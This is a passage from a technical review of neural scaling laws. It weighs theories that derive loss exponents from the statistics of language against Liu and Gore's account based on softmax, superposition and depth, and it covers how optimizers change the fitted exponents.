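Omitting the floor affects the test of the formula less. It flattens both the slope of H_n against n and the slope of the loss against D, and where the two fits cover the same range of losses, it reduces both slopes by the same factor, which cancels. The formula could therefore be right even though the fitted values of γ and a_D are both too small.

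One way around the problem is to measure how much the loss falls each time the context doubles, because the floor cancels in the difference between H_n and H_2n. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, did this for 500 digitized books and 500 scientific papers, using four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and contexts of up to about 130,000 tokens. The gain from doubling fell as a power law over three orders of magnitude in context length, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38, and they found no length beyond which more context stopped helping.

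This supports the assumption about γ far beyond the 16 tokens of the original fit. But the measured value also depends on the model used. On the same books, the exponent was 0.27 with the smaller Qwen model and 0.36 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. With β = 0.9, these would give data exponents of 0.15 and 0.20, a bigger difference than predicted between TinyStories and WikiText.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the raw loss instead, mostly on web pages and Wikipedia. The loss was still falling at contexts of about 10,000 characters, but much more slowly than its decline at short contexts would suggest. A floor above zero would produce both this slowdown and the steady power law in Lufkin and colleagues' loss differences, although the two groups used different texts. On poems, the loss seemed to reach a plateau.

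### Mastering what lies within the horizon

The derivation assumed that a network makes perfect use of every token within its horizon. Suppose instead that the network's error in using tokens at distance n shrinks as (D/D_n)^(−δ) once D exceeds D_n, the amount of data needed to detect correlations at that distance. Adding up these errors over all distances within the horizon gives a loss that falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). On TinyStories, the data exponent would be 0.1 for a learner with δ = 0.1, and 0.185 for learners with δ = 0.5 or δ = 5.

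The constant δ is a property of the learner, and Cagnetta and colleagues say that whether it is large enough, meaning greater than γ/(2β), clearly depends on the architecture. They expect kernel methods, shallow networks and models that count short sequences to fail this condition, because the number of possible contexts grows so quickly with n. They suggest that it may hold for a class of deep networks trained with advanced optimizers, possibly including state-space models such as Mamba. So although they describe the exponent as set purely by language statistics, they claim this only for the class of learners that meet the condition.

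This is a more precise definition than "trained well enough", but the theory gives no way to calculate δ from an architecture or an optimizer. A developer with a new recipe would have to train models with it on several amounts of data to find out whether it belongs to the class. Those runs could be small, since short contexts are enough to estimate δ, provided δ is the same at long ones.

Cagnetta and colleagues made this check for one GPT-2-style network on TinyStories, with contexts of up to 12 tokens. For each context length, they used only datasets at least ten times larger than the detection threshold, fitted a floor, and measured the slope of the loss above it. All twelve slopes were steeper than the overall slope of 0.185. But they subtracted a floor only from the losses at each context length, not from the overall loss, so the twelve slopes are not comparable with the overall one.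 If half the overall loss were irreducible, the twelve slopes would have to exceed 0.37 to meet the condition.

Scheibner and colleagues found some support for the general picture when they trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its loss at short contexts quickly approached its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. But they also found that four well-trained models disagreed considerably at contexts below 100 characters, although three of them agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. They tested the models on texts other than the training data, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in what the models were trained on.

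Another weak point is the assumption that a network can't use information from a given distance until it can detect pairwise correlations at that distance. Convolutional networks can beat the resulting exponent, γ/(2β), on synthetic hierarchical languages, so it is not a strict ceiling.

#### Beyond a few tens of tokens

With the largest datasets in these experiments, the horizon was only a few tokens to a few tens of tokens. If β stayed the same, ten thousand times more data would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to roughly 4,000 to 6,000. A forecast for a large language model therefore depends on both power laws and fast learning holding at distances where nobody has tested them together.

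*SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド(Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language)* (Nakaishi, 2026) is a set of slides presenting the work to language researchers in Japan. Nakaishi asks what happens once structure larger than a sentence matters. He or she considers the theory a considerable success, but finds it mysterious why language models learn a structure as soon as its correlations become visible and why the statistics of language follow power laws.

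### Hilberg's hypothesis

The power law for H_n is much older than neural scaling laws. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts. Their uncertainty fell as they saw more of the preceding text, up to about 100 letters, and Shannon estimated a floor of 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter. Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that the same data fitted a decline proportional to n^(−1/2) with no floor.

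In its modern form, Hilberg's hypothesis is that the total uncertainty of a text of t tokens is a part proportional to t plus a part that grows as t^b, with b between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about each new token then exceeds its floor by an amount that shrinks as t^(−(1−b)), so γ = 1 − b. Hilberg estimated b to be 0.5.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives Hilberg's hypothesis from Zipf's law, and then derives limits on the scaling exponents from Hilberg's hypothesis. Suppose the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.25). After t words, a reader has met most words whose expected count is at least 1, and the number of such words grows as t^(1/1.25) = t^0.8. A text twice as long therefore has about 1.7 times as many different words. This growth is called Heaps' law, and it means that the chance that the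 next word is new falls as t^(−0.2).

Dębowski connects words to uncertainty with an artificial source of text called a Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a fact's number and its truth value, and the numbers follow Zipf's law. A truth value is unpredictable when its fact first appears and stays the same afterwards. The extra uncertainty per token is then proportional to the rate at which new facts appear, so b = 0.8. Hutter, and Michaud and colleagues, analyzed the same process with skills in place of facts.

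#### A ceiling on the data exponent

An ideal predictor given the whole training text before the test can use everything that any network could have learned from it, so no recipe can do better. Under Hilberg's hypothesis, this predictor's reducible loss after D tokens falls as D^(−(1−b)), which gives a_D ≤ 1 − b.

The number of parameters limits the scaling exponent in a similar way. A text of t tokens contains about t^b bits that help predict what follows, so a network that can store N bits can hold the useful information from only about N^(1/b) tokens. Its loss can fall no faster than N^(−(1−b)/b), so a_N ≤ (1 − b)/b. With b = 0.8, the upper limits on the exponents are 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters. For a Santa Fe process, these limits equal the exponents that the quantization model predicts.

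The value of b depends heavily on the method. Dębowski and Lufkin and colleagues report these estimates:

| Method | b | Ceiling on a_D |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's experiment, as read by Hilberg | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lempel–Ziv compression, a simple method of shortening files | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| A stronger compression method, billions of tokens | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Language models, texts of a few thousand characters | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
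| Lufkin and colleagues, larger language models, long documents | 0.56 to 0.66 | 0.34 to 0.44 |

Both Chinchilla estimates of the data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, exceed the ceilings estimated by compression, which could not happen if those were true ceilings. The ceilings estimated with language models are high enough to allow both exponents. Lufkin and colleagues also found a lower b, and so a higher ceiling, with the larger model of each family than with the smaller one. The ceiling estimates therefore partly reflect the quality of the predictor, and a better predictor may raise them further.

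Dębowski's first two steps need strong assumptions. The simplest derivation of Heaps' law treats words as independent draws, but real words come in bursts, and Dębowski has to weaken the bound to allow for this. The Santa Fe process treats text as a list of independent, unchanging facts. Few people would describe real text that way, and Dębowski presents the process only as an abstraction. The last step, from Hilberg's hypothesis to the ceilings, is the most general, but it bounds the loss on the worst later passage, not the average one. Dębowski also doubts that derivations of this kind can fully explain the wide spread of measured exponents.

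If γ is the same at every scale, the ceiling on the exponent for TinyStories is 0.325. The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues gives 0.185, which is 57% of that ceiling because the factor 1/(2β) is 0.57. A learner that was not limited by when pairwise correlations emerge from the noise could therefore have a considerably larger exponent on the same text. Cagnetta and colleagues also raise the possibility that an undiscovered class of architectures and learning algorithms has larger exponents.

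#### Correlations that hardly fade

When β is below 1/2, γ/(2β) is larger than γ, so the formula gives a value above the ceiling. β may be this low at long distances. Scheibner and colleagues measured the mutual information between characters, the number of bits one character gives about another at a given distance, in a large collection of web pages. It fell steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters and then very slowly, as distance to the power −0.12, out to thousands of characters.

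Mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation when the correlation is weak, so this corresponds to a β of about 0.06. The formula would then give a data exponent of 2.7 for γ = 0.325, far above any that researchers have observed. With β this small, detecting correlations ten times further away would take only a third more data, so the horizon would grow too quickly to limit the loss.

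If tokens behave as characters do, the exponent at large scale would depend on how fast a network learns to use distant text, which depends on δ and therefore on the recipe. Correlations in the Wikipedia text were weaker and seemed to fall off more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters, so different collections may reach this range at different points, or not at all.

### Where the text follows no power law

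Code does not fit the theory's assumptions well. Lufkin and colleagues found that in public Python and Rust repositories, the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about 1,000 bytes and then declined. For proofs written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, the gain peaked at a few hundred bytes. They did not fit a power law to either, so there is no single γ to put into the formula. The slope for a model trained on a mixture of prose and code might change with scale.

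*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline of H_n in prose to the reader's uncertainty about which grammar produced the text, which shrinks as the text goes on. The resulting power law above a floor fits most of the measurements very well, but the losses of Qwen and Llama models keep falling at the longest contexts, where the predicted curve levels off.

The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues also does not predict the model exponent. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive one from Zipf's law for a much simpler predictor, which uses only the previous token and represents each token by a fixed random vector. Its error depends on the dimension of these vectors, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent. The predicted curves closely match experiments on WikiText2 and OpenWebText, but using only one token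 of context leaves out most of what H_n describes.

Neural scaling laws may not require power laws in the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained transformers on random walks, which are sequences of steps between connected points of a network. The correlations in these sequences do not follow a power law, so β is undefined, but the transformers' loss still fell as a power law.

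## The rival account: exponents fixed by generic parts of the model

If a loss can follow a power law when the data do not, something in the model or its training must be able to produce one. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper from MIT, name three such causes. They argue that current language models form one universality class, with exponents that come from parts nearly all of them share. Different text, or most changes in architecture, would then alter only the prefactors. Their law for the test loss is

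L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + E

where τ is training time, m is the width (how many numbers the network uses to represent each token), ℓ is the depth (its number of layers), E is the irreducible loss and the c's are prefactors.

### Training time: learning to be certain

A language model's last step, the softmax, turns a list of scores called logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its probability, and one whose logit is 10 higher gets about 22,000 times. A model therefore needs large logits to make confident predictions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that growing these logits makes training slow.

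The analysis uses a one-layer "student" network that learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" with the same design. If the student's weights start near zero, they soon point in the same direction as the teacher's, and after that they mainly grow. The student's progress can then be tracked with one number, β, the typical size of its logits. The teacher's logits have a much larger typical size, β*.

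Once β is large, the student assigns high probability to the right answer on most inputs. The remaining loss comes from inputs where the two highest scores are nearly tied. The teacher's logits are so large that it still puts almost all its probability on the top answer, while the student splits its probability between the two. Suppose the two scores differ by 0.1 before multiplication by β. Of the probability the student gives to these two answers, 73% goes to the right one when β = 10, and more than 99.99% when β = 100.

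The close calls that still matter are those with a gap below about 1/β. Their share of all inputs is proportional to 1/β and each adds a similar amount of loss, so L ∝ 1/β. The slope of this loss with respect to β is proportional to 1/β^2. Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope:

dβ/dt ∝ 1/β^2, so β^3 ∝ t, and L ∝ 1/β ∝ t^(−1/3)

Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. The derivation requires only that the target distributions are peaked and that some inputs lie near a decision boundary. It doesn't depend on the frequencies of words or skills.

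In the toy model, Liu and colleagues varied β* from about 0.6 to 600. With a small β* the loss fell roughly exponentially, and with a large β* all the curves approached straight lines of the same slope on log-log axes. When they computed the loss and its slope directly, the powers of β were 1.15 and 2.26 instead of 1 and 2, which together imply a time exponent of 0.35. The exponent was again about 1/3 with power-law inputs, with extra layers, and in a small network that classified handwritten digits.

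The derivation does not explain why, with weight decay, the loss kept falling with an exponent of 1/3 even though β almost stopped growing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the student was still rotating towards the teacher's direction and that the gradients for rotation vanish in a similar way, but they have no derivation for this case.

For language models, they first checked whether next-token distributions are peaked enough. The floor of the original Chinchilla fit, 1.69 nats, is an upper limit on the average entropy of these distributions. Random logits would need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to produce entropy that low, which is above the value of about 4.55 where the peaked regime starts. They then evaluated saved checkpoints of the Pythia models and fitted a power law plus a constant to each model's loss, measuring time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The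 fitted exponents were very close to 1/3, and the curves for different model sizes coincided after the constants were subtracted. The logits grew at about the predicted rate and then levelled off while the loss kept falling, as in the weight-decay experiment. The Olmo models gave similar exponents.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to attention, where a transformer uses a softmax to decide how much each earlier token contributes. Every softmax that has to approach a peaked distribution adds its own t^(−1/3) term to the loss, even though the loss depends on an inner softmax in a way much more like a squared error.

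### Width: crowded representations

A network represents each token as a direction in a space of m dimensions. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, but vocabularies can exceed 50,000 tokens and m is at most a few thousand. The network therefore has to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so if the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, it falls as 1/m.

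To test this, Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) trained a small network to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct it. They set how often each feature occurred and separately controlled the degree of superposition by changing the weight decay. The network represented only the most common features under strong weight decay, but it represented all of them when the weight decay was negative, which pushed each feature's vector towards unit length.

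Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−α). A network without superposition keeps the top m features and loses the rest, so the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). This is the quantization model's argument, with features in place of skills. With strong superposition, the measured exponents followed the rule max{1, 2(α − 1)}:

| α | Width exponent, weak superposition | Width exponent, strong superposition |
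|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

When α is above 1.5, the exponent depends on the data again, because only about m^2/2 directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another. The remaining, rarer features overlap heavily, and their total frequency falls as m^(−2(α−1)). The rule is empirical. The paper explains its two limits but cannot predict where one gives way to the other.

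Liu and colleagues examined the output matrices, which hold one vector per token, of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia). The mean squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies had an α near 1, so the rule gives a width exponent of about 1. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. But depth tends to grow with width within these families, so the exponent may reflect both. The overlaps also concern only the output matrix, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they therefore do not show what limits the loss in the rest of the network.

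### Depth: averaging out errors

Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to a running representation. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that most layers do similar work and that adding more of them averages out their errors. Each of the ℓ layers supplies about 1/ℓ of the total change, with an error of order 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is of order √ℓ · (1/ℓ) = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum the loss grows as the square of the error, so the added loss scales as 1/ℓ.

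If the layers were instead successive small steps along a smooth path, each step's error would be of order 1/ℓ^2. The total error would be of order ℓ^(−3/2), and the loss would fall as 1/ℓ^3.

In toy experiments, student networks with 6 to 48 layers were trained to imitate a teacher with 128. When each of the teacher's layers had its own random weights, the depth exponent was close to 1. When the teacher's layers were identical, which produces a smooth path, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 as training converged. So the depth exponent depends on the function the network has to learn. The claim that it is 1 for language models assumes that text is not a smooth target in this sense.

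The evidence from real models favours averaging. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the representations of 99.6% of tokens by small, similar amounts. Deeper Pythia models made proportionally smaller changes per layer, and successive changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which a smooth path would not produce. Liu and colleagues fitted a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 to the Chinchilla runs, which excludes 3 but is otherwise imprecise. They say they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same exponent.

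### The model and compute exponents

A large transformer has roughly N = 12m^2·ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, a developer can make the network wider and shallower or narrower and deeper. The sum c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ is smallest when

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore the same at every size, so width and depth both grow as N^(1/3). Both loss terms then fall as N^(−1/3), which gives a model exponent of 1/3. Doubling the width and the depth takes eight times as many parameters and halves this part of the loss.

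The model exponent of 1/3 is unrelated to the 1/3 in the time law. The first arises because parameters grow as the cube of the network's linear size, and the second comes from integrating a gradient that vanishes as 1/β^2. A family of models that grew only in width would have a model exponent nearer 1/2 until the depth term became the limit.

In single-pass training with comparable schedules, the number of tokens D is roughly proportional to training time, which gives a data exponent of 1/3. With the parameter and data exponents both at 1/3, the compute exponent is 1/6, and the best split of compute keeps the ratio of parameters to tokens fixed. Halving the reducible loss then takes 64 times as much compute.

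### Fits to three families of models

Liu and Gore fitted the law to three sets of runs, first with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values and then with them free to vary. Farseer is a family of models whose width and depth grow in exact proportion.

| Runs | Exponent for | Theory | Free fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models | time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
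| Chinchilla, 235 runs | width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The exponents are near the predicted values in every case, although Farseer's exponent for parameters is about three standard errors too low. The time exponent has the best support, since each Pythia model supplies a whole training curve. For width and depth, Liu and Gore fitted three constants to only six usable Pythia models, and they acknowledge that the narrow range of model sizes makes those results less conclusive. Farseer can't separate the effects of width and depth because the two always change together.

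The choice of runs also favours agreement. Liu and Gore left out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, on the grounds that the law holds only for well-trained models. They chose these numbers to minimize the uncertainty of the fit with fixed exponents and then ran the free fits on the runs that remained. Other analyses of the Chinchilla runs give different data exponents:

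| Analysis of the Chinchilla runs | Data exponent |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, one term for parameters | 0.28 |
| Liu and colleagues, separate terms for width and depth | 0.30 |
| Liu and Gore, the same with 10 runs left out | 0.34 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, one term for parameters | 0.37 |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, a separate curve for each model size | 0.3 to 0.6, mean 0.41 |

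One third lies in the middle of this range, so the runs are compatible with the theory, but they cannot single it out.

The compute exponent has weaker support. Liu and Gore grouped the runs by compute, located the best model size in each group, and found that the loss at these points followed C^(−1/6) closely. But they located the points by fitting curves that already assume exponents of 1/3, so this is more a consistency check than a new test.

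The three mechanism papers and the position paper all come from one group. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore co-wrote all four, and Ziming Liu co-wrote the three on mechanisms. All three also worked on the paper that introduced the domino effect, which derives exponents from skill frequencies. Cengiz Pehlevan, who co-wrote the one-third paper, helped develop the kernel theories. But the training runs behind the fits come from other groups.

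Independent work covers parts of the account. *On residual network depth* (Dherin, 2025) proves that adding layers to a residual network is equivalent to enlarging an ensemble of shallower networks. This supports the averaging picture but does not yield a loss exponent. The attention paper credits the one-third law for the output softmax to both the paper by Liu and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Kühn and colleagues. The most relevant independent experiments are in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, by Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov.

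### Changing the data while keeping the learner fixed

Training the same learner on different data should change the exponents if the data determine them, but only the prefactors and the floor if generic parts of the model determine the exponents.

#### Random walks on graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues ran their random walks on a network of 8,192 nodes. Each node was a token, and the next token was equally likely to be any of the current node's neighbours (about 13 on average). Neither the correlations nor the node frequencies follow a power law. The test loss of two-layer transformers, minus a fitted floor, still fell as a power law, with exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curve had about 7 times the squared error of the power law for model size, and about 24 times for data.

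When the number of connections per node in the data followed a power law, the results were similar, though the fit for model size was slightly worse.

The transformers also learned less efficiently than a much simpler program that counts how often each node follows another. The counting program has a data exponent of 1 on this task, so the two learners have different exponents on the same data.

Barkeshli and colleagues next moved step by step towards natural language, training the same kind of two-layer transformer each time. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which picks each token by looking only at the one before. More complex texts came from trained transformers with one or two layers. As a rough measure of complexity, they used the lowest fitted loss floor, which estimates the entropy:

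| Training data | Entropy (nats) | Model exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

It is the model exponent that falls sharply as the text becomes more like natural language, while the data exponent stays within about 0.1 of 0.5. (The paper labels the model exponent with a subscript D, for the quantity held fixed, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.)

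The model exponent was 0.98 for bigram text and 0.50 for web text, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that data change only the prefactors. These networks have two layers, widths m from 128 to 4,096, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the parameter count N is about 50,257m + 24m^2. If the loss fell as 1/m, the model exponent would be about 0.8 for every text.

Liu and Gore's law is meant for large, well-trained models, and these networks saw only 50 tokens of context. Some of the data also fall outside the conditions of the one-third law. Random logits would reproduce the entropy of the bigram text with a standard deviation of about 3, below the value of about 4.7 where the peaked regime starts for that vocabulary. On the graph, every permitted step is equally likely and every other step is impossible, so the near-ties that slow training in the one-third derivation do not arise.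 The data exponent of 0.41 for web text is compatible with 1/3, given a spread of 0.09 between model sizes.

The results also depend on how thoroughly Barkeshli and colleagues tuned the training. They found that the fitted exponents changed with the range of runs included, and that the graph results required a careful search over learning rates. They add that the power law in N might disappear with the best possible optimizer and settings for each model size, because small models often fail from poor training rather than lack of capacity.

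#### Toy models with adjustable data

The superposition toy model is a more controlled test because the researchers could change the feature frequencies without changing anything else. With strong superposition, the loss followed a power law with an exponent near 1 whether the frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as the power law i^(−1.2). With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did, and the frequencies determined its exponent.

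The same model therefore follows either account, depending on the weight decay used in training. Language models appear to be on the strong side without any special weight decay. Liu and colleagues did not establish why, though they suspect the softmax and cross-entropy loss.

#### Transformed data

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, altered real data instead, training transformers on three text collections and other networks on images and speech. Reversible re-encodings, such as multiplying the inputs by an invertible matrix, left the scaling curves nearly identical. Changes that destroyed information, such as rounding many values to the same one, flattened the curves towards a higher floor.

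They describe the second case with a modified Chinchilla law. If a fraction ρ of the information relevant to the prediction survives, the data prefactor B is multiplied by ρ^(−ν) and the loss floor rises by an amount that grows with 1 − ρ, but the exponents stay the same. For next-token prediction, ν was about 0.19, so losing half the information raises the prefactor by only 14%. They report that the law recovers the data exponent to within 3% when they transfer it from one kind of transformation to another.

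This agrees with Liu and Gore's view that data change the prefactors and the floor. But a reversible re-encoding keeps most of the structure that the data-based theories rely on, so they often predict the same result. A smooth re-encoding, for example, leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged. The proof that exponents survive re-encoding also applies only to the best possible learner. Encryption is reversible, but a transformer trained on encrypted text would learn almost nothing. For the transformations that lose information, Han and colleagues built fixed exponents into the law they fitted, and a rise in the floor can look like a change in slope.

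### An early regime and a late one

Liu and Gore propose that the two accounts describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, the softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent moves to 1/3. They place the language-statistics exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 in the early stage and the Chinchilla exponents in the late one.

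The toy model behaves differently at small and large β, so a change of regime is plausible. But only the Chinchilla exponents come from fits with a loss floor, and that difference alone could explain the gap. Showing a real change of regime would require a single set of runs, fitted with a single floor, in which the slope steepens as the predictions become more peaked.

The accounts also disagree about what limits training. In the language-statistics theory, a network needs more text to detect weaker correlations. Liu and Gore argue that once a dataset is large and diverse enough, the number of steps limits training, so repeated passes over the same text could keep lowering the loss. In the repeated-data experiments of Xu and colleagues, the amount of unique text still mattered after they had tuned the number of passes. But they used at most 400 million tokens, which may be too few for Liu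 and Gore's argument to apply.

### When the class would change

This account also predicts stable exponents for untried recipes, as long as they keep strong superposition, many layers that do similar work, and a softmax that has to learn peaked distributions. Its advantage for forecasters is that developers can check these properties with little compute. The softmax is visible in the design, and developers can measure the overlaps between token vectors and the changes from layer to layer in a small trained model.

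Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, to stay in the class if the mechanisms are unchanged. The group's papers also describe changes that could take a model out of it. A model that used a hierarchy of tokens, instead of one distribution over the whole vocabulary, might avoid the peaked regime and so change the time exponent. Layers that built on one another's results instead of averaging could change the depth exponent. An optimizer that found a better path than plain gradient descent could steepen the loss curve. The optimizer's effect is the easiest of these to test, and researchers have since measured the one-third law under seven optimizers.

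## What happens to exponents when the optimizer or training settings change

Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to that parameter. Most other optimizers first rescale the gradient using a matrix called the preconditioner. AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Muon, a newer optimizer used to train the Kimi K2 language model, rescales a layer's whole gradient matrix at once. The gradient is much larger in some directions than in others, and Muon makes the update about the same size in every direction. Shampoo and SOAP do something similar with matrices built up from past gradients.

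If slow progress in the weak directions limits training, an optimizer like Muon could make the loss curve steeper as well as lower.

### What the kernel theory predicts

In the kernel theory, the error along the k-th direction shrinks at a rate equal to that direction's eigenvalue, k^(−b), and the target's power along that direction is k^(−a). If the preconditioner is the inverse square root of the matrix with these eigenvalues, the rates become the square roots of the eigenvalues, k^(−b/2), and b/2 replaces b in the formulas for the exponents.

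In the earlier example with a = b = 1.5, gradient descent has learned about 100 directions after 1,000 steps, while the preconditioned version has learned about 10,000. The time exponent, (a − 1)/b, doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, and the compute exponent, (a − 1)/(1 + b), rises from 0.2 to about 0.29. The model exponent stays at a − 1 = 0.5, because N parameters can still adjust the output in at most N directions. A preconditioner should therefore help when training steps are the bottleneck, but make no difference when a network trains long enough that only its size limits its performance.

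These numbers assume that every step uses an exact gradient. To learn 10,000 directions in 1,000 steps, a network needs at least 10,000 examples, or ten per step, and the number needed per step grows as training goes on. With a fixed batch size, the data become the limit, so the data exponent stops at 0.5 and the compute exponent at 0.25. Even so, the theory predicts a different slope for each optimizer on the same data and architecture. *Learning Curves for SGD on Structured Features*, a 2021 analysis of small-batch training, also finds that the effect of batch size at fixed compute depends strongly on b.

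### A controlled experiment with random features

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, tested the idea in a simple, fully controlled model. Each input was a list of 1,000 numbers, with the variance of the i-th number proportional to i^(−(1+s)). They repeated the experiment for six values of s, and they regard s near 1 as typical of language. The network had N fixed random features, with N from 25 to 5,000, and learned only their weights. They fitted the slope of the loss against N to the five largest values of N.

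They compared five optimizers. Two were plain gradient descent and SignGD. A diagonal preconditioner stood in for AdamW, and an inverse square root for Muon. The last was the natural gradient, which uses the full inverse and so learns every direction at the same rate. SignGD's losses were too noisy to give a usable slope at most values of s. The other four gave these exponents:

| Optimizer | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
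|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Diagonal (stand-in for AdamW) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Inverse square root (stand-in for Muon) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Natural gradient | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

At s = 1, the natural gradient's exponent is 2.6 times that of gradient descent. However, Ramani and Jain computed the natural-gradient solution exactly, in one step, and stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps at every model size. The difference in loss between the two methods is therefore the loss that gradient descent had not yet removed when it stopped.

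That unfinished part accounts for the difference in slope. At s = 1 and N = 5,000, gradient descent's loss was about 86% above that of the exact solution. If the gap was negligible at N = 200, its growth over a 25-fold increase in N lowers the slope by ln(1.86)/ln(25), or 0.19, close to the measured difference of 0.20. The gradient-descent curves also bend, as we would expect if larger networks increasingly ran out of training steps before converging. A straight line explains only 81% of the variation at s = 1 and 25% at s = 2.

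So 0.12 is the average slope of a curve that is levelling off, not the model exponent of gradient descent, and a longer run would have given a higher number. Ramani and Jain describe their results as finite-budget exponents and say that part of the advantage comes from the limited number of steps. The experiment still supports the kernel theory's picture, in which N sets the same limit for every optimizer and a good preconditioner reaches it sooner, since the Muon stand-in came within 0.02 of the exact solution at every s in the same 2,000 steps.

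Developers also stop training before convergence, but they usually add steps as they add parameters, which this experiment did not do. The experiment also leaves out feature learning. Ramani and Jain propose testing their explanation directly by training transformers of four sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters, with both AdamW and Muon, on ordinary web text and on a version with a flatter spectrum. If their explanation is right, Muon's advantage should shrink on the flattened text. They estimated that the test would take about 120 hours on an A100 GPU, but had no budget to run it.

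### Seven optimizers with tuned learning rates

Comparing optimizers at one learning rate, which sets the size of each step, measures how fast a particular run improves, but a forecaster needs to know the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of data. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, who proposed the one-third law for softmax outputs, also worked on this paper.

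Their model is a single softmax layer that learns to copy the top answer of a fixed teacher, with 128 possible answers and fresh random inputs at every step. They split its loss into two parts. One part exists because the student's logits are still too small, which is the mechanism behind the one-third law. The other exists because the student's weights point in slightly the wrong direction, since every random batch knocks them off course. Each part falls as its own power of training time:

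| Optimizer | Exponent, logits too small | Exponent, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| SGD (gradient descent on random batches) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Adam | 0.48 | 0.08 |

With SGD, the total loss follows a single power law with an exponent near 1/3. With Adam, it falls quickly at first and then slows down as the second part of the loss begins to dominate, so no single exponent describes the run.

A higher learning rate reduces one part of the loss by making the logits grow faster, but increases another by pushing the weights further from where they should be. In an idealized version of the theory, these parts under SGD are proportional to (ηD)^(−1/3) and η^(2/3)·D^(−1/3), where η is the learning rate and D is the amount of data. The best η does not depend on D, so the loss falls as D^(−1/3). Under an idealized Adam, the two parts are proportional to (ηD)^(−0.4) and η^(0.8)·D^(−0.2). They balance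 when η shrinks as D^(−1/6), and the loss again falls as D^(−1/3).

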